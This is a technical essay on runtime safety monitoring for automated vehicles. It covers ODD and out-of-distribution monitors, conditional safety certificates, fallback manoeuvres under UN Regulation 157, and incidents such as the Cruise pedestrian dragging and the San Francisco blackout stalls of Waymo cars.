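σ is novel if it satisfies none of S₁, …, Sₘ

An example catalogue for a two-lane motorway has three entries, one of which is "alone in the right-hand lane". A single entry like this covers many exact situations, but it also covers some that nobody tested. The formula looks only at the car's position and at whether other cars are in range, so it is true at any speed and in any weather. The example's model of the road contains only lanes and cars, so a pedestrian ahead wouldn't make the situation novel either. (As printed, the formula also tests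 the edges of the left lane instead of the right. Because the entries are readable, an expert has a fair chance of spotting a slip like this, which would be much harder to find inside a neural network.)

Saxena and colleagues use their monitor to decide which data to record, since a modern car's sensors can produce about 5 GB a second. This seems a better use for novelty detection than emergency braking, at least for now. A needless alarm then uses some storage, and the recording gives engineers a new situation to test.

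Mauritz's monitor is part of a dependability cage, a design that pairs it with a second monitor that checks the system's behaviour against its requirements. Later versions have concentrated on checking the requirements. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a cage, built for a parcel-delivery project, that leaves out Mauritz's test-based monitor. This cage uses LiDAR to look for obstacles in a zone around the car's braking path, and rejects camera images whose sharpness falls below a threshold. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe this as monitoring the ODD, but neither check compares the conditions with a written ODD. Like automatic emergency braking, the obstacle check treats a missing echo as a clear road.

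Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, check perception by comparing two neural networks, one that lists the objects in the camera image and one that lists those in the LiDAR data. A monitor checks that the lists agree, within thresholds set by experiment, inside a region that depends on the car's speed and steering. They tried this on a model car in a laboratory. The comparison can reveal a lorry that only one network detects, but if heavy rain hides the lorry from both, the lists agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

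### Checking conditions against a written ODD

An ODD monitor checks measured conditions against the formula in the specification and raises an alarm when the formula is false. The calculation is simple enough to verify, so most of the difficulty is getting correct inputs.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design (2025)* makes two separate claims in its safety argument for driverless trucks: that the truck classifies the conditions correctly, and that it correctly works out from them whether it has left the ODD. If the truck mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it can keep driving outside its ODD even if it reasons correctly from that classification. The argument therefore uses the rate at which the truck fails to detect snowfall as an indicator to monitor after release. Measuring that rate requires an independent record of the weather, such as one from a roadside station.

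The limits in the formula can also be wrong. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines the conditions for an automated parking system, classing rain as light below 2.5 mm an hour, moderate from 2.5 to 7.7 mm, and heavy above that. At runtime, a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, uses measured conditions to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. This gives earlier warning than a yes-or-no answer, because confidence can fall before the car reaches a limit.

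They also refine the limits automatically from simulations, but somebody needs to check the result, because two rules in the printed example can contradict each other. In dim light with poor visibility, the first rule places a car outside the ODD if it travels faster than 43.79 km/h. The next places it inside if it travels faster than 56.64 km/h and the rain is below a limit. A car at 60 km/h can satisfy both rules, which would place it inside and outside the ODD at once. A solver like the one that checked the parking-lot specification earlier could find this contradiction before release, but it could not detect a limit that is consistent with the other rules and too permissive.

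### Spotting roadworks in advance

The best reason to measure the conditions is that the car can sometimes detect the boundary before crossing it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability (2026)* distinguishes three cases at an ODD boundary, using intensifying rain and a construction site as examples. The car may anticipate the boundary and arrange a planned handover to a remote operator, detect the boundary and start a fallback, or fail to notice it and keep driving outside the ODD.

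Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026), in *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios*, try to predict when a car whose ODD excludes roadworks is about to leave that ODD. A neural network finds roadwork-related objects in each camera image. The software uses these detections to calculate the distance to the nearest object, the probability that roadworks are present, and a risk score that also includes workers and their vehicles. It then smooths all three values over time so that one mistaken detection doesn't trigger an alarm.

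In a qualitative evaluation of two scenarios, one with roadworks on a straight road and one with roadworks just after a turn, the software could detect the ODD exit in advance. Two scenarios are too few to show how often the software would miss roadworks or raise an alarm over a stray traffic cone.

Smoothing matters most after the turn, because it delays the alarm. The method uses an exponential moving average, which updates the smoothed value s from each new measurement x:

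new s = a·x + (1 − a)·old s

Suppose a is 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.5, and the measured probability jumps from 0 to 0.9 as the car rounds the corner. After n images, s is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 0.5 at the eighth image. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in that time. These values are invented, but any setting that suppresses more false alarms also adds delay.

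The monitor also needs to determine whether the car is approaching, entering, passing through or leaving a work zone. A car 100 metres before the first cone still has time for a planned handover, but once it is among the cones it has already left its ODD. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles (2026)* points out that earlier detectors generally treat each image separately and do not distinguish these stages.

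The amount of warning a monitor must give depends on the response it triggers. Mehmed (2020), in *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems*, estimates a "forecast horizon" for a monitor that checks whether a planned path would hit an obstacle or leave the road. The monitor must predict far enough ahead for the emergency action to finish in time. A monitor that detects ODD exits has the same requirement, and a planned handover needs a longer horizon than emergency braking.

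### Unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning researchers have approached the problem with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which flag inputs that differ too much from a model's training data. An OOD detector therefore estimates part of E rather than D. It requires a measure of difference but doesn't need a list of dangerous conditions.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the example of a neural network that reads traffic signs to explain why the two boundaries differ. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have had too few examples to learn from. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in its training data. An ODD monitor might not flag the last two cases, and an OOD detector might not flag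 the last one.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how far these boundaries diverge. Their application is a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only about 64% of the images in the original training set met the ODD they had specified, so they trained the network on those alone and added three monitors:

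- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the specified limits for landing.
- The OOD monitor measures four properties of each image (brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the number of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor looks inside the network and rejects a detection if the internal values fall outside the ranges typical of correct detections.

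The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The table gives the share of all images that each monitor rejected and the share of errors it caught, both calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% |
| Model scope | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch a share of errors equal to the share of images it rejected. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than this on ordinary images, while the model-scope monitor did about twice as well. Leaving the ODD was a poor predictor of failure. The network, trained only on images from inside the ODD, was right on about 78% of images outside it, compared with 80% of those inside.

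The OOD monitor was much better at catching errors when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. In the heaviest of three levels of simulated fog, it caught 96% of the network's errors. But it also rejected 94% of the images the network got right, which were 71% of the foggy images, so almost none of the network's output could be used. With strong random noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these failures, but the model-scope monitor caught only about 6%, probably because the noise had disrupted the internal values that monitor relies on.

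The experiment separates the question of whether an input is unfamiliar from the question of whether the model will get it wrong, which are easy to confuse. Together, the three monitors rejected about 39% of the images that the network had got right, and a car that rejected that share of its correct detections would be barely usable. That figure is only a rough guide for driving, because runway images are very different from city traffic and there are better detectors than checks on four image properties.

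The simplest detector is easier to trust. It measures an image's brightness and number of edges with a few lines of code, which could be verified without trusting a neural network. But we can't prove that the network will correctly interpret an image whose brightness and number of edges are ordinary.

### Guarantees that depend on conditions

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, start from the safety argument. Unlike the certificates in certified control, they are written by engineers before the vehicle is released. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how to derive ConSerts. Each guarantee in a ConSert has conditions, which may be demands on other systems or evidence that the vehicle must collect while driving. On the road, the software checks which conditions hold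 and relies only on the guarantees they support.

The example is two lorries driving close together to save fuel. A person drives the first lorry, and software controls the speed of the second. The safe gap follows the RSS formula given earlier, so it depends on the second lorry's response time and braking. Rain can affect both, since it weakens the radio link between the lorries and makes the road slippery.

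The table applies the formula to two lorries travelling at 80 km/h, using invented values. The first lorry can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and the second might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared before it responds.

| Conditions | Response time | Braking the second lorry can count on | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, good radio link | 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 8.5 m |
| Dry road, weak radio link | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 19 m |
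| Wet road, weak radio link | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.5 m |

Without runtime evidence, the lorries would always have to keep the largest gap and lose much of the benefit of driving together. With it, they can set the gap for the worst case in current conditions rather than in all conditions. If the weather changes, they lengthen the gap instead of stopping, so a needless alarm only wastes some fuel.

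A weakness of ConSerts is that they let the lorries drive closer together when the evidence indicates good conditions. If a sensor reports a dry road when the road is wet, the second lorry follows at 19 metres or less when it needs 40. The sensors and the software that interprets them therefore belong to the trusted base. ConSerts also don't account for any influence that the engineers left out, such as worn tyres. How early they warn depends entirely on the evidence they use.

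### When rain turns heavy

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 mph in an ODD that allows rain below 7.7 mm an hour. A shower strengthens steadily from 5 to 15 mm an hour over two minutes. The rain crosses the limit after 32 seconds.

A direct monitor must measure the rain. If its gauge reports the average over the past minute, the reading reaches 7.7 mm after 62 seconds, which is half a minute late. By then the car has driven about 670 metres outside its ODD. A shorter average would respond sooner but fluctuate more, so near the limit the car might repeatedly leave and re-enter its ODD. Weather radar could give a warning before the shower arrives, but the safety case would then depend on the radar service.

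The certificate trigger depends on how many LiDAR readings the rain removes, not on the 7.7 mm limit. In the earlier estimate for snow, a certificate depends on about 150 readings and fails if two neighbours are missing. If each reading has a small probability p of being lost, the chance of a refusal is roughly 150p². At 20 certificates a second, losing 0.1% of readings leads to a refusal about every five and a half minutes, and losing 1% leads to one about every three seconds. Refusals therefore become frequent quite suddenly, but this could happen well before the ODD limit or long after it, depending on the sensor and the size of the drops.

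If the LiDAR still works well in the rain, the certificate trigger can miss the greater danger of the wet road. At 50 mph, the Highway Code's stopping distance is 53 metres, including 38 metres of braking. If the rain reduces the friction coefficient to 0.4, braking takes about 64 metres and the whole stop about 79. With a stationary car 55 metres ahead, every LiDAR point can still be beyond the required 53 metres, so the monitor accepts the certificate. The car then brakes too late and hits the other car at about 30 mph. An ODD monitor could prevent this without measuring grip, because the designers excluded heavy rain partly for its effect on the road.

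The reverse happens in light rain if a passing lorry throws mud over the LiDAR unit. The rainfall is well within the limit, so the ODD monitor raises no alarm, but the blocked readings prevent a certificate and the car brakes. The two methods catch different failures because the ODD monitor measures a condition that tends to accompany danger, while the certificate requires evidence about the lane itself.

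After a shower ends, a rain gauge and a check on LiDAR point density can both fail to detect that water is still standing on the road. The gauge reads zero, and the LiDAR points are dense because the air is clear. Catching this requires an ODD limit on surface water and a sensor that can measure it.

### The price of using both

If a car can drive only when its certificate is acceptable and its ODD monitor detects no violation, it stays in C ∩ D. Its designers can then rely on the weaker claim from earlier, C ∩ D ⊆ V, that acceptance implies safety inside the ODD, because the monitor adds the missing check that the car is inside it. The monitor would also catch the shuttle's wrong turn onto an unmapped road, provided the shuttle's position estimate is correct.

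When several monitors are used together, their needless interventions add up, except for those that coincide. Dario and colleagues' three monitors needlessly rejected 16%, 15% and 7% of all images when used separately, a total of 38%, and 31% when used together. The errors they caught also overlapped, so the second and third monitors each added less protection than they would have provided alone. A car also loses some driving that would have been safe, such as in heavy rain on a road that drains well.

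The effect on the trusted base depends on what the ODD monitor is allowed to do. If it can only block actions, a bug in it can't make the certificate monitor accept bad evidence, so the proof about large obstacles still holds, although the wider claim about heavy rain depends on the ODD monitor. But if a report of dry conditions can shorten the required stopping distance, as in a ConSert, even the proof about obstacles covers the right distance only when that report is correct. A designer who wants to keep the trusted base small should therefore start from the longer distance and let the ODD monitor only add restrictions, although the car will then drive more slowly on dry days.

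## What the vehicle does after a certificate fails

Every extra monitor makes a car intervene more often, so the argument for certified control relies more on its premise 5, that intervening is safer than continuing. Whether that premise is true depends on where the car can stop and what it needs to get there.

### Where the car should end up

A fallback is the car's response to a refusal or to leaving its ODD, and it should end in a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. Reasons for entering it include a breakdown, a software failure, leaving the ODD and a driver ignoring a request to take over.

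The definition doesn't set a minimum standard for the stopping place. Proposed guidance for new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the concept needs a minimum standard. On this view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably a Level 3 system, even if its developer calls it something else.

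Each fallback has its own envelope:

| Fallback | What it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Brakes, grip and room behind the car | Ice, or a vehicle following closely |
| Slowing in lane | The position of the lane until the car stops | A bend with faded lines, or much faster traffic |
| Pulling over | A view to the side and rear, and a free space | Parked cars, a narrow bridge, or a person beside the car |
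| Driver takeover | An attentive driver and several seconds | A sleeping driver, or a sudden hazard |
| Remote assistance | A radio link and a free operator | A network failure, or too many requests at once |

Remote assistants advise the car, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle, while remote drivers steer it themselves. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) point out that an assistant can help only after the car has stopped. A remote driver can take over while the car is moving but needs a steady network connection, which may be available on only parts of a route. Their comparison is based on reasoning about a lorry route rather than on trials, and Hans works for a company that sells remote driving.

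Certified control also makes remote assistance harder. If the sensor readings don't support a certificate, a person's advice won't change the readings, and the monitor will still reject the certificate. The designers could let the assistant override the monitor, but then the assistant, the video feed and the radio link would all become part of the trusted base.

### How long the last certificate lasts

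Braking in lane has an advantage over the other fallbacks, because the car can stop on road that the last accepted certificate already covers.

The car doesn't even have to brake at once. Let d be the distance that the last certificate covered, x the distance travelled since its readings, v the current speed and a the deceleration the car can count on. The car can still stop on checked road as long as

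d − x ≥ v²/(2a)

At 50 mph, the Highway Code's stopping distance of 53 metres includes 15 metres for a human driver's reaction. A computer that reacts almost instantly could wait about two-thirds of a second before braking and still stop within that distance, which is long enough for 13 more LiDAR scans. A monitor that applied the stopping-distance formula could therefore ignore an occasional certificate failure caused by a snowflake, and the formula is simple enough to verify.

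Neither the certificate nor the formula accounts for a child who runs into the lane after the last accepted scan. The formula also leaves out the traffic behind the vehicle.

Gentle braking also uses more road than the certificate covers. From 70 mph, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 122 metres, but a certificate based on the Highway Code covers only 96. A designer who wants gentle stops has to require a longer clear distance in every certificate, which causes more refusals.

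### Ten seconds' notice

UN Regulation No. 157 sets unusually exact rules for a fallback. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature that can drive at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads. The current rules are the 01 series of amendments, published as United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), with later supplements. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running record of changes, the first four supplements do not change the timings below. The fourth restricts ordinary lane changes and revises the wording about when a driver can switch the system back on.

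The sequence is as follows:

1. The system issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. For a bad-weather front, missing lane markings or a failure, it must do this on detection. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to be able to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond.
2. It carries on driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning.
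3. If the driver still hasn't responded, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure it may start immediately.
4. The manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, in the place that carries the least risk in the circumstances. The system should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

A separate rule covers imminent collisions, for which the system may brake as hard as it can.

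At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 163 metres to stop at the gentle braking rate. For a planned event, the system therefore has to ask the driver to take over more than half a kilometre in advance, unless it slows down while it waits. This works for a car that can detect roadworks or the end of its ODD from a distance.

The ten-second wait is much less suited to a missing certificate. A car that judges 20 certificates a second would need about 200 of them to cover the wait, and it has just failed to produce one. The exception for severe failures would allow the car to stop sooner, but the regulation reserves that term for failures with a very low probability, and refusals in snow are probably too common to qualify. A designer would probably have to make the car slow down during the wait, which the regulation permits, so that certificates become easier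 to obtain.

The driver's readiness is also uncertain. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before it must issue a transition demand. If the system used all the time allowed, a driver who fell asleep just after the last confirmation could be asleep for 55 seconds before the stopping manoeuvre had to begin. At 130 km/h the car would cover about two kilometres in that time, which is acceptable only if the automation can drive safely throughout.

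### Looking behind before pulling over

The regulation requires systems that drive faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that they can reach a safer place to stop. If no vehicle is visible in the target lane, the system must assume that one is approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors. The assumed speed of that vehicle is 30 km/h above the speed limit in an ordinary lane, up to 160 km/h, and much lower on a hard shoulder.

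The car should aim not to make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared. Suppose the other driver begins to brake 0.4 seconds after the lane change starts, and the car is moving towards a slower lane, where the regulation accepts a half-second gap. If u is the imaginary vehicle's speed and v the car's own, the clear distance needed behind the car is

0.4(u − v) + (u − v)²/(2 × 3.7) + 0.5v

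With u at 160 km/h, this gives 87 metres if the car is travelling at 80 km/h, but 169 metres if it has slowed to 40 km/h. A car that brakes before looking for a gap must see nearly twice as far behind it, so slowing in lane can leave it unable to pull over.

Robotaxis have no driver to ask to take over, and Regulation 157 doesn't cover them. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules aren't in force yet, but they will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). A fifth supplement to Regulation 157 would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

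### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, but also hit the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, who published their report in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact, but stay where it was after hitting a person head-on. A side camera captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

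The robotaxi had already stopped in a poor but stable position, then left it for one its software rated as better. That decision relied on perception when perception was least reliable. Stopping requires little information and staying put requires even less, but to pull over, the car must establish that the space around and underneath it is clear.

Jackson and colleagues' LiDAR certificate would probably not have prevented the car from moving off with the pedestrian underneath. At 7.7 mph the car can stop in a very short distance, and the sensor's field of view passes over anything lying against or beneath the car, so the monitor could have accepted a certificate that the lane was clear while the pedestrian was under the car. A certificate for moving off after a collision would need different evidence, perhaps from sensors under the car. Without that evidence, the car should wait for a person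 to inspect it.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Stopping can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation came faster than the assistants could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

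These requests aren't certificates, but a car that won't proceed until it receives confirmation behaves much like a car whose monitor has refused.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, until requests rose far above the usual level at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself.

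The figure of 1,593 overstates the number of refusals at dark signals, because it includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been about 23 long stops for every 100 crossings. The true ratio must be lower, though Waymo's figures don't show by how much.

The number of cars that people had to move is also uncertain. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials put the number at more than 60, which is consistent with the remaining 4% of stops. Waymo notes its count of manual retrievals includes cars parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which they did so.

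The consequences were serious in a few cases. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January hearing, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three that affected the fire department. In one, a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and in another, a Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. The agency also lists seven incidents in which Waymo cars blocked public transport.

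The city identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks the true number was higher because staff were too busy to record everything. It also admits that it can't easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power failure.

### When a whole fleet refuses at once

The event shows the risk of treating refusals as independent. One confirmation request an hour from each of 800 cars may be manageable when the requests are spread out. But a power failure, a fog bank or a faulty software update can make hundreds of cars refuse within minutes, because they share the same software and surroundings.

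A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly this overwhelms the fallback. Suppose 829 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. In normal conditions, each car sends a request once every five hours of driving. The fleet then sends about 2.8 requests a minute, which keeps about three assistants busy on average.

Suppose that in a blackout each moving car asks for help once every half hour. The cars initially make 27.6 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. After ten minutes, about 65 cars are waiting. The queue grows until about 229 cars, more than a quarter of the fleet, are stationary and the rest make only 20 requests a minute. Each stationary car then waits over 11 minutes. Eight more assistants, for a total of 28, would have been enough to prevent the lasting queue.

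Real queues can be worse, because stopped cars block one another. Fortune (2025) quotes a resident who counted five Waymo cars crowding one intersection. Smith observed the same problem and suggests that assistants may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Koopman told Fortune the event was a failure of operational management. That seems right, because most cars could handle most of the signals, but the company hadn't planned for so many simultaneous requests for help.

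Emergency services, which needed clear roads, were also busier than usual. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting over two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. They had met similar delays during an emergency in June 2025. A blackout therefore makes cars stop at a time when a stationary car does more harm than on an ordinary day.

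Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. The second change enlarges the certifiable set by assuming that the region is marked correctly and that dark signals there really are dark. This seems a sensible trade, since the alternative was a jammed street. But it relies on somebody marking the region in time, and on a radio link that a larger disaster might cut.

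At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to the county transport authority (SFCTA), the city and the company agreed that they had relied too much on emergency workers to remove stranded cars. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them.

### A rule for intervening

The comparison used earlier for refusals caused by bugs assumed that an intervention removes the danger completely. A more realistic version allows some danger to remain. Let q be the chance that continuing is unsafe, given that the certificate is missing, and H the average harm if it is. Let r be the share of that harm that remains after the fallback, and F the expected harm that the fallback itself causes. The car should intervene when

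qH > qrH + F

or, rearranged, when

q > F / ((1 − r)H)

The right-hand side is a threshold. If the chance of danger is below it, the fallback does more harm than good.

The table below applies the rule to a motorway at 70 mph and a quiet street at 20 mph. All the values are invented, including the units of harm. The chance that continuing is unsafe is 1% in every row, close to the share of justified refusals in the earlier example.

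| Action | Harm from the original danger | Harm from the fallback | Total | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway: continue | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Motorway: emergency stop in lane | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2% |
| Motorway: slow down and pull onto the shoulder | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.1% |
| Street: continue | 0.20 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Street: stop in lane | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.0125% |

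The calculation assumes that stopping on the motorway carries a 2% chance of a rear-end crash that does 80 units of harm, and that stopping on the street carries a 0.05% chance of one that does 4. On these numbers, premise 5 is true on the street by a wide margin. On the motorway, it is false for an emergency stop but true for pulling over, so whether it holds there depends on whether a shoulder is available.

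The values for a blackout would be different. Suppose one stop in 500 on the quiet street delays an ambulance, and each delay does 200 units of harm. This adds 0.4 to the expected harm of stopping, which makes stopping worse than continuing. A car that used the ordinary values would still stop, because those values include only its own risks.

A monitor can't easily measure q, but it can identify which check failed. If a certificate contains a point inside the stopping distance, the generator has probably reported a real obstacle, and q is high. A single density failure in falling snow suggests that q is much lower. A persistent density failure is more worrying because the generator may have left out an obstacle. The designers could set a response for each type of failure in advance, by road and speed, if they accept that the component that identifies the road becomes part of the trusted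 base.

A motorway car should not, though, simply drive on whenever that has the lower calculated risk, because the monitor would then no longer constrain a generator with a persistent bug on the fastest roads. The rule is better used to identify roads where the fallback is too dangerous, so that the designers can provide a safer one or exclude those roads from the ODD.

### Slowing down before stopping

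Reducing speed is often the easiest improvement, because a slower car needs less evidence. Suppose a car at 50 mph drives into fog that limits its usable readings to 40 metres. It needs 53 metres at that speed, so the monitor does not issue a certificate. At 40 mph it would need 36 metres and could get a certificate again.

Slowing to 40 mph at 4 metres per second squared takes 1.1 seconds and about 22 metres. That leaves about 31 metres of the road covered by the last certificate, and the car can stop from 40 mph in 24 metres. It can therefore try slowing down first and still have room to stop if the next certificates fail. On a motorway, the danger from faster traffic behind limits how much the car can slow down.

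Aniculaesei and colleagues use graded responses in their parcel-delivery vehicle. It has five driving modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, control by a remote driver, control by a driver on board, and an emergency stop. In limited autonomy, the vehicle drives more slowly and its monitor checks a smaller zone for obstacles. The researchers require a remote driver to oversee this mode because it weakens the safety criteria. After an emergency stop, only a safety driver can release the brakes. This rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi where it was.

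If the zone shrinks only as much as the braking distance does, the car meets the same standard at a lower speed and needs no extra supervision. If the zone shrinks further, to let the car squeeze past an obstacle, somebody has to take responsibility for the lost margin. Synergistic Simplex also uses a graded response, which helped it complete more routes in simulation.

Graded responses need hardware that still works after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, treat the response to a fault as something designers must decide before choosing the car's components. The car may have to continue normally, continue in a reduced way, or only stop, and each policy requires different equipment to keep working after the fault.

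They combine overlapping sensors with a formula in which each extra sensor adds less than the one before. If two sensors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 to detecting obstacles, together they provide

1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8

If the better sensor fails, the remaining 0.5 is about 63% of the original capability. If reduced driving requires 70% and stopping requires 50%, the car can stop but can't keep driving slowly unless its designers add a sensor. These percentages are invented, and Ferreira and Fallahi's case study also uses synthetic values, so neither shows how much equipment a real car needs. They also warn that the formula isn't a probability model and doesn't account for problems that affect several sensors at once, such as fog.

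The method's second test checks each direction separately. A car that loses its rear sensors may keep nearly all its overall capability and pass the first test, yet be unable to check for the vehicle that Regulation 157 requires it to assume is approaching from behind. It can still brake in its lane, but it can no longer pull over as a fallback.

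## How the choice of envelope affects the safety case

Designers can also avoid a dangerous fallback by keeping the car off the roads where it would need one. Narrowing the ODD this way makes it easier to argue that the car is safe wherever it drives. But the car then drives less, and it may reach the edge of its ODD more often.

### Where the envelope enters the argument

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe in a stated environment. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* explains the appeal of using an ODD to define that environment. The ODD restricts where the automation has to work, which limits what the developer must argue and test. But the developer must also ensure that the car won't leave the ODD.

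*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for safety case arguments. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context. For a car, the operating context consists of the operational design domain (ODD), the tasks the car performs by itself and the scenarios it may meet.

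The first of these claims depends on a good description of the context, so the template requires a separate argument that the description is complete and detailed enough. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the designers of an office robot list "walls" and "doors". LiDAR may fail to detect a translucent door, so the list must also include materials.

Developers also use the envelope to choose tests. They work out which scenarios can occur inside it and look for the hazards in each. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an open city street. If a scenario is missing from the list, nobody has analysed its hazards, and the car can encounter it without leaving its ODD.

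The envelope is also an assumption that the car has to enforce as it drives. The car must recognise the boundary, and the claim about driving outside the envelope needs a plan for what happens there. Certified control can stop the car at a boundary that nobody wrote down, but the developer still needs a written envelope to define what the safety claim covers and what to test.

### Three sources of harm

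Suppose a developer wants to estimate the harm, R, to expect from 1,000 hours of intended driving. It has three parts:

R = T₁h₁ + T₂h₂ + Nh₃

T₁ is the number of hours in which the monitor accepts certificates whose assumptions hold, and h₁ is the average harm per hour in that time. This harm isn't zero, because other drivers can still hit the car. T₂ is the number of hours of silent failure, when an assumption is false, and h₂ is the average harm per hour in that time. N is the number of interventions, whether they follow a refusal or an exit from the ODD, and h₃ is the average harm per intervention.

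The example below uses invented values for a robotaxi service. Let h₁ be 0.001 units of harm per hour, h₂ be 1 unit per hour and h₃ be 0.01 units per intervention.

| Condition | Hours per 1,000 | Share of time with a false assumption | Refusals per 100 hours | Length of each spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or light rain | 900 | 0.01% | 1 | – |
| Heavy rain | 70 | 1% | 10 | 30 minutes |
| Snow | 30 | 5% | 100 | 3 hours |

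At these lengths, heavy rain begins 140 times and snow 10 times. If the ODD excludes a condition, each new spell forces the car out of its ODD and triggers a fallback. The developer can choose between three ODDs:

| ODD | Coverage | Harm with valid certificates | Harm from silent failures | Harm from interventions | Total harm per 1,000 hours driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or light rain only | 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.59 | 2.9 |
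| Heavy rain as well | 97% | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| Snow as well | 100% | 1.00 | 2.29 | 0.46 | 3.8 |

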